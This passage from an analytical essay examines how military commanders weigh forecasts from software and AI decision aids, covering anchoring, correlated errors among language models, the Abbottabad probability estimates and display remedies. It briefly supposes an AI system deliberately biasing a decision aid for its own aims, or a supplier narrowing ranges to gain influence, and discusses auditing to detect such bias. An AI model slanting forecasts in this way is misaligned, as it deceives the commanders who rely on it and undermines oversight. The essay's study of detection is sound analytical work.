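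A warning would probably work better if it included the direction of the bias. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found that people who want to be accurate move further from an anchor only when they are sure which way to adjust. A commander told only that "this system may be biased" would not know which way to adjust. If she were told that "this system has understated casualties," she would know to raise her estimate, though she might raise it too far unless she also knew by how much the system had understated them.

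Rival software would help the auditor as well as the commander. If two systems typically err by a factor of two and their errors are independent, comparing their figures on about 227 plans would reveal a bias of a factor of 1.2 in one of them. That is twice as many cases as before, but nobody would have to carry out the plans. The comparison would not show which system is biased, and it would not detect a bias they share.

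Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, extends Crawford and Sobel's model to a receiver with unbiased evidence of her own, and shows that this evidence may make the sender's messages less informative. One possible reason is that a sender who expects the receiver to rely partly on her own evidence has less to lose by exaggerating. A commander with a strategic supplier should still want a second source, but she cannot assume that it will make the supplier more honest.

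Discounting extreme figures works best against large biases. If an unbiased aid would project 1,200 casualties for a river crossing, a projection of 100 would probably prompt the staff to ask questions beforehand, and an auditor could detect a bias of that size from very few results. A projection of 1,000 would arouse no suspicion. These defenses are therefore weakest against small biases, which matter little in a single crossing but could change many decisions in a long air campaign with a fixed threshold.

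### Evidence from fielded systems

There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has deliberately biased a fielded military decision aid, or that an AI system has biased one to pursue its own aims. Unintended biases are easier to find, such as the high loss predictions that Dupuy criticized before the 1991 war. Outsiders might never learn of a deliberate bias if the formula is secret, as the KGB score's was.

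The nearest recent allegation is that a "policy preference" built into Claude, Anthropic's language model, could leave troops with ineffective weapons and armor. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said this in a television interview while defending the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026). Anthropic had refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. WTOP's *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) describes Claude as deeply embedded in classified military systems, including some used in the Iran war.

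Michael's claim was about what the model might do, and he cited no slanted output. An open refusal is also easier to deal with than a distorted number, because the user knows something is missing.

On 27 August 2026, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. It was based on the premise, which the government later abandoned, that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after deployment. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*,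 reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling and that a separate case was still pending in Washington.

Lin also wrote that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Lin thereby rejected the case for singling out one company but did not establish how risky such models are. The court was reviewing the government's reasons and did not compare the model's forecasts with outcomes.

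The lack of a proven case of bias is weak evidence that fielded aids are unbiased, because auditing them requires someone to keep recording forecasts and results. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

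## Competing estimates: the Abbottabad raid and correlated AI models

A commander who distrusts one estimate can ask for others, but then she has to decide what to do if they disagree and how much to trust them if they agree. In the spring of 2011, President Barack Obama's advisers put the probability that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from 30% to 95%. All these figures came from people, but a commander with several forecasting systems could face a similar spread.

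### The figures Obama heard

The CIA found the compound by following a courier. In Schar School's *On Eve of 9/11, Intelligence Insiders McRaven and Morell Describe the Hunt*, Michael Morell, then a senior CIA official, recalls that it took two or three years to learn the courier's real name and another couple to find his phone number. The courier had told someone by phone that he was "with the same people as before", which suggested he was working for al-Qaeda again. But surveillance could not confirm that bin Laden was at the compound, according to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers*. Much of the evidence also fitted another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

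The table combines figures from *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014), WUSF (2014) and emptywheel's *Obama took big risk in deciding to go after bin Laden* (2011), all of which draw on journalists' accounts.

| Who gave the estimate | Probability that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team hunting him | 90–95% |
| Most people at a key meeting in March | about 80% |
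| Michael Morell | 60% |
| Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center | about 40% |
| Red team, a group with instructions to question the evidence | 30–40% |

It is unclear whether Leiter's 40% was his own estimate or the red team's.

Morell attributed the differences between the estimates mainly to past experience, since everyone was looking at the same intelligence. Hot Air's *Obama planned to try Bin Laden in federal court if he surrendered* (2012) quotes this explanation from a book by the journalist Mark Bowden. Morell had worked on the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, and he thought the case for those weapons had been much stronger than the case for bin Laden's presence. He added that even a human source who placed bin Laden in the compound would not have taken him above 60%. Taken literally, this is inconsistent, because he was already at 60% without such a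 source, and a source with any credibility should have raised his estimate.

Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and called the question a coin flip. He later said on television that the odds were 55–45. According to Kompas (2011), he also told the raid team that he had felt "fifty-fifty confidence" that bin Laden was there.

Friedman and Zeckhauser take this to mean that he settled on a probability of about 50%. John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes their reading, citing Obama's remark that the probabilities "disguised uncertainty". People do say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, but 55–45 is an odd way to express complete ignorance, so Obama probably had at least a rough number in mind.

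### Whether to average the spread

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that disagreement alone is no reason to think an event less likely. Suppose that 40% of the marbles in one urn are red, and 80% in another. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of getting a red one, and not knowing which urn it came from doesn't change that. Similarly, a president who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally credible should act as if the probability were 60%. If he finds the higher estimate twice as credible, he should use 67%.

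Averaging 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% gives 69%, well above Obama's 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that he either gave the low figures too much weight out of caution or fell back on 50%, as people often do with complicated questions. They think a president may reasonably demand a high probability before he risks a raid, but should not also lower his estimate because he fears failure.

The 69% average depends on giving the four figures equal weight. Most people at the March meeting gave estimates near 80%, so an average over advisers might have been higher. Friedman and Zeckhauser would also discount the red team's 40% estimate, because the team's instructions biased it downward. Without that estimate, the average rises to 78%.

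The red team's work can be useful even if its number is discounted. If analysts looking for reasons to doubt the case still gave it a 30% or 40% chance, it had survived a hostile review. Any other explanation they found for the evidence would have been worth checking, whatever probability they gave it.

Averaging is appropriate only if the analysts have the same evidence. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, two analysts start with a 5% probability that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but each analyst lacks the other's evidence. If the two discoveries are independent, the arms imports multiply the odds by 8.14 and the exercises multiply them by 12.67. Together they give odds of

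(5 / 95) × 8.14 × 12.67 ≈ 5.4 to 1

or a probability of about 84%. Two low estimates can therefore justify a high one. If Morell was right that everyone had the same intelligence about Abbottabad, averaging was more defensible there.

Doubt still matters when deciding whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report how far their estimate might move in the next month, which they call its responsiveness. Suppose the estimate is 70% and the president would order a raid at anything above 50%. If another month of study could only move the estimate to 60% or 80%, waiting would not change his decision. If there were a 15% chance of learning that bin Laden was definitely elsewhere, waiting might prevent a raid on the wrong house. But Obama also had to consider that bin Laden might notice the surveillance and leave.

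The gap between 50% and 69% probably did not affect the decision. Bowden reports in *The Hunt For ‘Geronimo’* that Morell supported the raid despite estimating only a 60% chance that bin Laden was there. Obama ordered it with an estimate of about 50%. Bin Laden was there, but this one outcome is weak evidence about who had judged best, because a 95% probability makes it only 1.9 times as likely as a 50% probability does.

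There is little sign that the CIA team's number anchored Obama. The agency brought him the case and its team leader gave the highest estimate, but his own final estimate was far lower.

Friedman and Zeckhauser limit their argument to the probability of a single event. They think a range of possible casualty totals should not be reduced to one number. If two systems project 400 and 1,000 casualties for the river crossing, a commander who sees only the average of 700 might not prepare for 1,000.

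### Rival models that make the same mistakes

Obama's advisers at least had different careers, whereas language models from rival companies learn from much of the same text, so their agreement may mean less than it seems to. For the preprint *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, scored as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

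The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the pairs, with a mean of 0.77. Excluding 154 questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data raised the mean to 0.78. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, and averaging their estimates would not remove this shared bias.

If k models are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average, as a share of one model's, is

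√[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k]

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this is √(2.54 / 3) ≈ 0.92, so averaging them cuts the typical error by about 8%. If their errors were independent, it would be √(1/3) ≈ 0.58, a cut of 42%. The table gives the results for other numbers of forecasters.

| Correlation between errors | Two forecasters | Three | Ten | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 (Spiro's models) | 6% | 8% | 11% | 12% |
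| 0.2 (within the range Spiro cites for people) | 23% | 32% | 47% | 55% |
| 0 | 29% | 42% | 68% | 100% |

If three casualty models each had a typical error of 300 and their errors were this closely correlated, their average would typically be off by 276, compared with 173 if the errors were independent. A staff that bought a second and third model would therefore gain little accuracy, but its commander might become much more confident when all three agreed, as she might with the parallel staff estimates described earlier.

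The correlation of 0.77 probably exaggerates how similarly the models reason, because some of it comes from chance in the events themselves. Suppose every question is a coin flip and two forecasters independently miss the true 50% by typically 27 points. Their errors would still correlate at about 0.77, because both are measured against the same unpredictable outcomes. Averaging three such forecasters would reduce their total error by only 8%, but it would reduce the avoidable part by 42%. Spiro's figures for people, 0.1 to 0.3, come from earlier research rather than these 568 questions, so the contrast between people and models is also uncertain.

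Spiro then tested whether the models' biases had spread to human forecasters. The test compared the crowd's forecasts before November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, with those after the following January, on 179 Metaculus questions that were open at the launch. After adjusting for movement toward the correct answer, Spiro found that the crowd had moved about 2.3% of the way to the models' forecasts. This resembles a weight of advice of 0.023, compared with the 0.14 that SAGE's volunteers gave its statistical model.

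The result was not significant (p = 0.36), but the test had only 23% power, so it would miss a real effect of that size about three times in four. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough for 80% power, but the standard calculation gives about 1,300. The test also used forecasts from models that did not exist in early 2023 as a stand-in for whatever people might have read in ChatGPT at the time.

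People and models may share errors even if neither has recently copied the other. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's bias varied across five subject categories much as the models' did (correlation 0.87). Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training data. Five categories are too few to establish this, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. But if Spiro is right, when an officer checks her estimate against a language model's, the two may match because the model has learned the same mistake.

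All three models are now several generations old. Newer models may share more or fewer errors, so a staff would have to measure the correlation between errors in the models it uses.

### A second human when the first disagrees with the machine

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a way to combine people and software without showing anyone the software's answer. A person and the software answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides.

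If each person is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m and all their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

h² + 2hm(1 − h)

If each person is right 70% of the time and the machine is right 80% of the time, the procedure would be right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three such people. It would also need an average of 1.38 people per question, compared with 2.42 for a vote that stops once two people agree.

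Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to answers that earlier researchers had collected, including two sets of geopolitical forecasts. On 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, it was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% fewer human judgments. The machine was a combination of statistical models, and the people had not seen any model's forecasts. On 422 questions from ForecastBench, where the machine was the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gain was 4.5 points.

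The machine alone was even more accurate in both sets, and in the four others that Berger and colleagues examined, probably because people tend to make the same mistakes. If the second person always gave the same answer as the first, every disagreement would be decided against the machine, and the procedure would be no more accurate than one person, or 70% in the example above. In the competition data, people agreed with each other far more than they agreed with the machine, so the second person must often have repeated the first one's error.

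An army might still prefer the procedure to the machine alone because a human approves every final answer. The army can also adjust the procedure according to how serious each kind of error is. For an air strike, it could raise the probability at which the machine's forecast counts as a "yes". At the highest setting, every forecast would count as a "no", and a strike would need the approval of both officers.

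Nobody used the procedure to make decisions in these studies. In a real headquarters, the second officer would know she had been called because of a disagreement, and might guess which answer came from the software. The staff would also need a separate rule for when casualty estimates count as disagreeing, since two numbers are rarely identical. They could instead ask whether casualties will exceed the commander's limit of 600.

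### What makes a second estimate useful

A second estimate can be worth having even if it's much less accurate than the first, as long as its errors are different. Suppose the software's typical error for the river crossing is 300 casualties. The table compares three possible second estimates, each combined with the software's estimate using the best weights.

| Second estimate | Its typical error | Correlation with the software's error | Typical error of the combination |
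|---|---|---|---|
| A similar model | 300 | 0.77 | 282 |
| An officer with separate evidence | 400 | 0 | 240 |
| A less accurate officer with separate evidence | 600 | 0 | 268 |

Even the officer with a typical error of 600 would help more than another model as good as the first, if the commander gave the officer's estimate only the 0.2 weight it warrants. A simple average of the officer's and the software's estimates would typically be off by 335, which is worse than using the software alone.

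A patrol that has counted the guns across the river might provide separate evidence if the software has only satellite images. A different method can also help when the evidence is the same. An officer who works from the losses in past crossings may make different mistakes from a program that simulates the battle, unless the program's designers took its loss rates from the same crossings.

Seeing the first estimate can greatly reduce this independence. Suppose that an officer and the software both have typical errors of 300, and that their errors are uncorrelated. If she sees the software's number and gives it a weight of 0.4 in her own estimate, the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to about 0.55. She should therefore record her estimate before she sees the software's.

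Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend giving all analysts the same evidence. If the two analysts who put the probability of an attack at 30% and 40% never shared their discoveries, nobody would arrive at 84%. Sharing evidence would seem to conflict with keeping estimates independent, but a staff can do both by having officers record separate estimates, then exchange evidence and estimate again. Friedman and Zeckhauser also suggest that one member of the team judge how plausible each estimate is without analyzing the intelligence. With the earlier estimates on record, that person could see which officers had changed their minds and ask what evidence had persuaded them.

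## Ranges, distributions and judging before seeing the number

A staff can protect its commander's judgment by asking for her estimate before she sees the software's, and by changing how the software's forecast is shown to her. Suppose the software behind the river-crossing briefing is typically off by a factor of two, with lognormally distributed errors. Her slide could then show the same forecast in three ways.

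| Display | What the commander sees |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | 1,000 casualties |
| Range | An 80% chance of between 410 and 2,430 casualties |
| Distribution | A curve with its median at 1,000, and a 77% chance of exceeding her limit of 600 |

To decide how much weight to give the software's estimate, a commander needs to know the software's typical error, which a range shows and a point estimate leaves out. Suppose she would have estimated 400 without the software and typically errs by a factor of 1.5. If the software estimates 1,000, a narrow range around that number should lead her to a very different estimate than a wide one would.

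| Software's 80% range | Software's typical error | Warranted weight | Her final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 790 to 1,260 | factor of 1.2 | 0.83 | 857 |
| 410 to 2,430 | factor of 2 | 0.25 | 505 |

The range therefore helps only if she gives a wide one less weight than a narrow one.

### Whether a range weakens the pull

In the four experiments of *The Interval Anchoring Effect*, ranges pulled people's estimates about as strongly as single numbers did, with no significant difference between the two. For example, people might consider a price within $800–1,200 for a computer, rather than whether they would pay more or less than $1,000.

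A range could pull estimates toward its middle or toward one of its ends. The evidence is mixed from the Israeli cadets who estimated when Georgian missiles would be ready. Their median estimate was close to the midpoint when the colleagues' range was 1–6 months, but at the bottom of the range when it was 12–18 months.

Researchers could show officers a forecast of either 800–1,200 or 400–1,600 casualties, both of which have a midpoint of 1,000. An officer who anchors on the midpoint would give the same estimate either way. An officer who first estimated 400 and adjusts only to the nearest end of the range would move to 800 with the narrow range and stay at 400 with the wide one. But a sensible officer would also move less with the wide range, because a wider range suggests a less accurate forecast. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to repeat the test with ranges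 that officers knew were random.

Experts seem able to admit uncertainty without losing influence. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) report 11 studies in which people did not dislike advisers who gave ranges or numerical probabilities. People did think less of advisers who said they were "not sure". According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, people also disliked it when confident-seeming advisers added "probably".

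Those studies measured what people thought of the advice and which adviser they chose, but *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) measured whether people followed it. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people recorded a forecast and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser, with or without a range. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw a range followed the advice slightly more, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

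The task in one of these studies closely resembled a casualty projection. In July 2020, participants forecast how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August, knowing that the total stood at 133,290. They then saw a forecast from one of 16 real models, such as 146,000 deaths, with or without a range, such as a 95% chance of between 140,000 and 158,000. The weight of advice was 0.48 without the range and 0.52 with it.

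The extra weight was useful here because the models were more accurate than the participants. But a range can also make a worthless number more persuasive. In one of the baseball studies, the adviser's numbers were random, and adding a range still raised the share of cases in which people chose them from 31% to 35%.

People followed advice equally often whether it came with a 75% range or a 95% range. This doesn't show that they ignore uncertainty, because a 95% range around the same forecast has to be wider. A better test would keep the stated probability at 80% and vary the range's width, as in the table above.

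Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may use a range to check whether their own estimate is reasonable. If so, the commander might abandon an estimate of 400 because it falls just below the software's range of 410 to 2,430, but keep an estimate of 420, even though there is almost as much reason to doubt it.

### Whether the range is honest

A range can also be too narrow. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which people's 80% ranges contained the right answer only 62% to 67% of the time. The causes of human overconfidence don't apply to software, but its designers may leave out sources of error, such as the possibility that the enemy surrenders. Dupuy's 50% margin of error for the 1991 war proved too narrow.

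If the software's 80% ranges contained the truth only 62% of the time, its typical error would be about 1.46 times what they implied on the logarithmic scale. A commander who also typically erred by a factor of two would give the software a weight of 0.5 when it deserved only

1 / (1 + 1.46²) ≈ 0.32

*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) notes that people's acceptance of AI advice depends partly on the confidence the AI reports. A supplier might therefore gain influence for its software by narrowing the ranges it gives. An auditor would need about 44 forecasts with known outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting that the share of outcomes within the ranges had fallen from 80% to 62%. Forecasts of daily medical evacuations would provide that many in six or seven weeks, but forecasts of casualties in whole wars would take more than a century.

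Another weakness of showing the chance of exceeding 600 casualties is that the commander may adopt it without using her own knowledge, since it directly answers her question. The 77% is based only on the software's forecast. If her own estimate of 400 is as accurate as the software's and their errors are independent, the combined estimate is 632, with a typical error of a factor of about 1.6, and the chance of more than 600 casualties falls to 54%. A better display would let her enter her estimate and its likely error, then recalculate the chance.

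### Words and numbers in national security

The staff could also replace the 77% with a word such as "likely". Critics fear that numerical probabilities make subjective judgments look scientific and so encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security professionals at two American military colleges. About 62% were active-duty US officers, mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents. The rest included civilian officials and foreign officers. Another 3,017 people took part online.

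At the National War College, 208 of the professionals read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces in a counterinsurgency. Some saw probabilities in words and others as percentages. They used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting to gather more information. In a middling version of the rescue, the hostages were "likely" (65%) to be in a compound in Syria, and if so, special forces were "very likely" (80%) to bring them out alive. At Air University, 199 others saw only this version.

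| Sample | Scenarios | Change in support for action when probabilities were numbers |
|---|---|---|
| National War College | All | −0.10 (not significant) |
| National War College | Middling hostage rescue | −0.92 |
| Air University | Middling hostage rescue | −0.81 |
| Online participants | All | −0.45 |

Of the nine versions the War College sample read, only the middling rescue showed a significant difference. That result alone could have been due to chance, but the Air University result makes that unlikely. Numbers also made people more willing to wait. At Air University, average support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

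Numbers may have made the risk of the rescue easier to see. Multiplying 65% by 80% gives only a 52% chance of bringing the hostages home, whereas "likely" and "very likely" both sound encouraging. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the extra caution reflected more careful thought or a reluctance to act on numbers. The caution was not necessarily an improvement, since the hostages could die during a delay.

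A second experiment tested how people produce probabilities rather than how they read them. The War College sample and 1,561 online participants judged the chances that statements about world affairs were true. The professionals' Brier scores were 14% worse when they answered in percentages than when they chose among seven phrases. Their answers averaged 26 points from 50% with percentages and 19 points with phrases, so they expressed more certainty than their accuracy justified. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers reduced the gap in Brier scores to between 6% and 11%, and the gap was not statistically significant among the better-performing half of the professionals.

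These results suggest that a commander should receive probabilities as numbers, but that her staff may need practice before they produce them. Friedman and colleagues cite one-hour training sessions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research program, that markedly reduced overconfidence.

The format also affects how people combine forecasts. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that people usually average numerical forecasts but become more confident with each matching verbal forecast, so two forecasts of 60% remain 60% while two of "likely" become "very likely". The added confidence makes sense if two staff sections have separate evidence, but if both took their answer from the same software, the commander would become more confident for no reason.

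### What official guidance asks for

American intelligence guidance has favored expressing likelihood in words. The 2015 version of Directive 203, on analytic standards, gives analysts a set of phrases for likelihood, each tied to a range of probabilities. Friedman and colleagues quote a Defense Intelligence Agency memorandum from the same year, which states that the agency "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood. They also note that Army manuals from 1997 and 2009 told planners to find the action with the best chance of success, but not necessarily to work out what that chance was.

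Allies assign different ranges to the same probability words. "Likely" covers 55–80% in the American directive, 55–75% on the British government's probability yardstick and 60–90% in NATO intelligence doctrine. The software's 77% would be "likely" to American and NATO readers but would fall in the gap between "likely" and "highly likely" on the British scale. A staff can avoid this confusion by printing the number beside the word.

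These scales were written for analysts' judgments about events and do not specify how software should display a casualty forecast. The Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI and NATO's 2021 principles both call for traceable and reliable systems, but neither requires a forecast to come with a range or an officer to record her own estimate first.

### Writing an estimate down first

The experiments by Rader, Soll and Larrick described earlier supported having people judge before they see advice. Designers of AI systems call such a requirement cognitive forcing, because it makes users think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. In one version, participants made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait for the suggestion,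 and in the third they saw it only if they requested it.

These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's answers did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so commanders might resist the most effective design. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others. Reliance on wrong suggestions is an incomplete measure of success, because a design that made people ignore every suggestion would score perfectly.

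In the original briefing, the commander's unaided estimate was typically off by 300 casualties. Suppose that writing it down before she sees the software's estimate lowers the weight she gives the software from 0.4 to 0.3. If the software's typical error is 600, the typical error of her final estimate falls from 300 to 277. If the software's is 150, hers rises from 190 to 215. Writing down an estimate first therefore helps most when nobody has tested the software, and can do harm when the software has a strong record, because she then gives good advice too little weight.

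A number can still influence people who have already recorded their own estimate. The pathologists recorded theirs two weeks earlier and still gave the program a measured weight of 0.44. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast and then received advice. They gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to a company's AI and 0.55 to both a personal AI and a human expert. A different measure, based on how far each person moved, gave lower weights of 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. Neither measure shows how much the advice would have influenced the same people if they had seen it before making a forecast.

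Writing also seems to make people more realistic about what they know. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, asked people, mostly students, to give ranges for unfamiliar quantities such as the area of Singapore. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true value. The 90% column draws on two experiments.

| Before giving a range, people | 50% ranges | 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
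| Made no explicit estimate | 35% | 35% |
| Thought of an estimate but did not write it | – | 35% |
| Wrote an estimate | 47% | 44% |
| Read someone else's estimate | 33% | 31% |

Thinking of a number without writing it down did not help. People who wrote one down rated their ability to estimate the quantity at 3.5 out of 10, while those who read a stranger's number rated theirs at 5.1. The centers of their ranges also shifted toward the stranger's number. A slide with 1,000 on it could therefore both shift the commander's estimate and make her more confident in her judgment. Writing down an estimate did not make people significantly more accurate, so its main benefit here was a range that better reflected their uncertainty.

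Some procedures for questioning experts ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best estimate, partly to avoid anchoring on that estimate. Mandel and colleagues tested this order in three experiments with 550 online participants, using questions with percentage answers. The order made no significant difference to accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, and it did not make the ranges wider or better calibrated.

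All nine comparisons nevertheless favored giving the range first, though the pooled effect was small (0.285 standard deviations). Average error was roughly 20 percentage points with the range first and 22 with the best estimate first. Mandel and colleagues doubt that so small a gain justifies three extra judgments per question. A commander who needs a worst case for her medical planning would make those judgments anyway, so she may as well make them first.

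### Warnings and reasons against the number

Warnings about overconfidence have weaker support. In Block and Harper's first experiment, some students read that people are usually too confident and were told to avoid this. Their 50% ranges for unfamiliar quantities contained the truth 38% of the time, compared with 29% for students without the warning. In a preliminary experiment, information about overconfidence had no effect without an instruction to avoid it. The warnings concerned confidence in general, so these results are only indirect evidence about whether a warning helps people resist a machine's number.

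In research that Mandel and colleagues summarize, Herzog and Hertwig tested a "consider the opposite" instruction. They asked people to imagine that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than the average of two estimates made without the instruction.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) applied the idea to anchors in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*. Car experts were less influenced by a suggested price for a used car when they listed arguments against it. The researchers based this remedy on selective retrieval, the theory that Röseler and colleagues now consider falsified. But listing arguments could work for other reasons, such as by reminding people of what they already know.

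Like any instruction to resist a number, this one could lead people away from a good forecast. The staff could reduce that risk by asking the commander why casualties might be higher than 1,000 as well as why they might be lower.

### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they improve judgments.

| Remedy | Evidence of improvement | Tests on professionals |
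|---|---|---|
| Record an estimate before seeing the number | Moderate, from several randomized experiments | Pathologists used it, but without a number-first group for comparison |
| List reasons against the number | Some, including a direct test on anchors | Car experts |
| Give a range before a best estimate | Small gain in accuracy | None in the 2020 experiments |
| Warn about overconfidence | Partial gain in honest ranges | None in the 1991 experiments |
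| Replace words with numerical probabilities | Changes decisions, but may not improve them | 407 national security professionals |
| Show the software's range | Slightly increases the weight of advice, whether the advice is good or bad | Intelligence cadets, without a point-estimate group |
| Show the chance of exceeding a limit | No direct test in the experiments above | None |

A ranking based only on tests of military professionals would put numerical probabilities first. But Friedman and colleagues compared numbers with words, so their results cannot show whether either format makes officers less likely to anchor on a machine's forecast.

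Recording an estimate first is also the easiest remedy to try. The chief of staff could hold back the projection until the commander had written down her own estimate and a range. Her staff could then calculate her weight of advice for each decision and compare it with the warranted weight once they knew how accurate she and the software had been.
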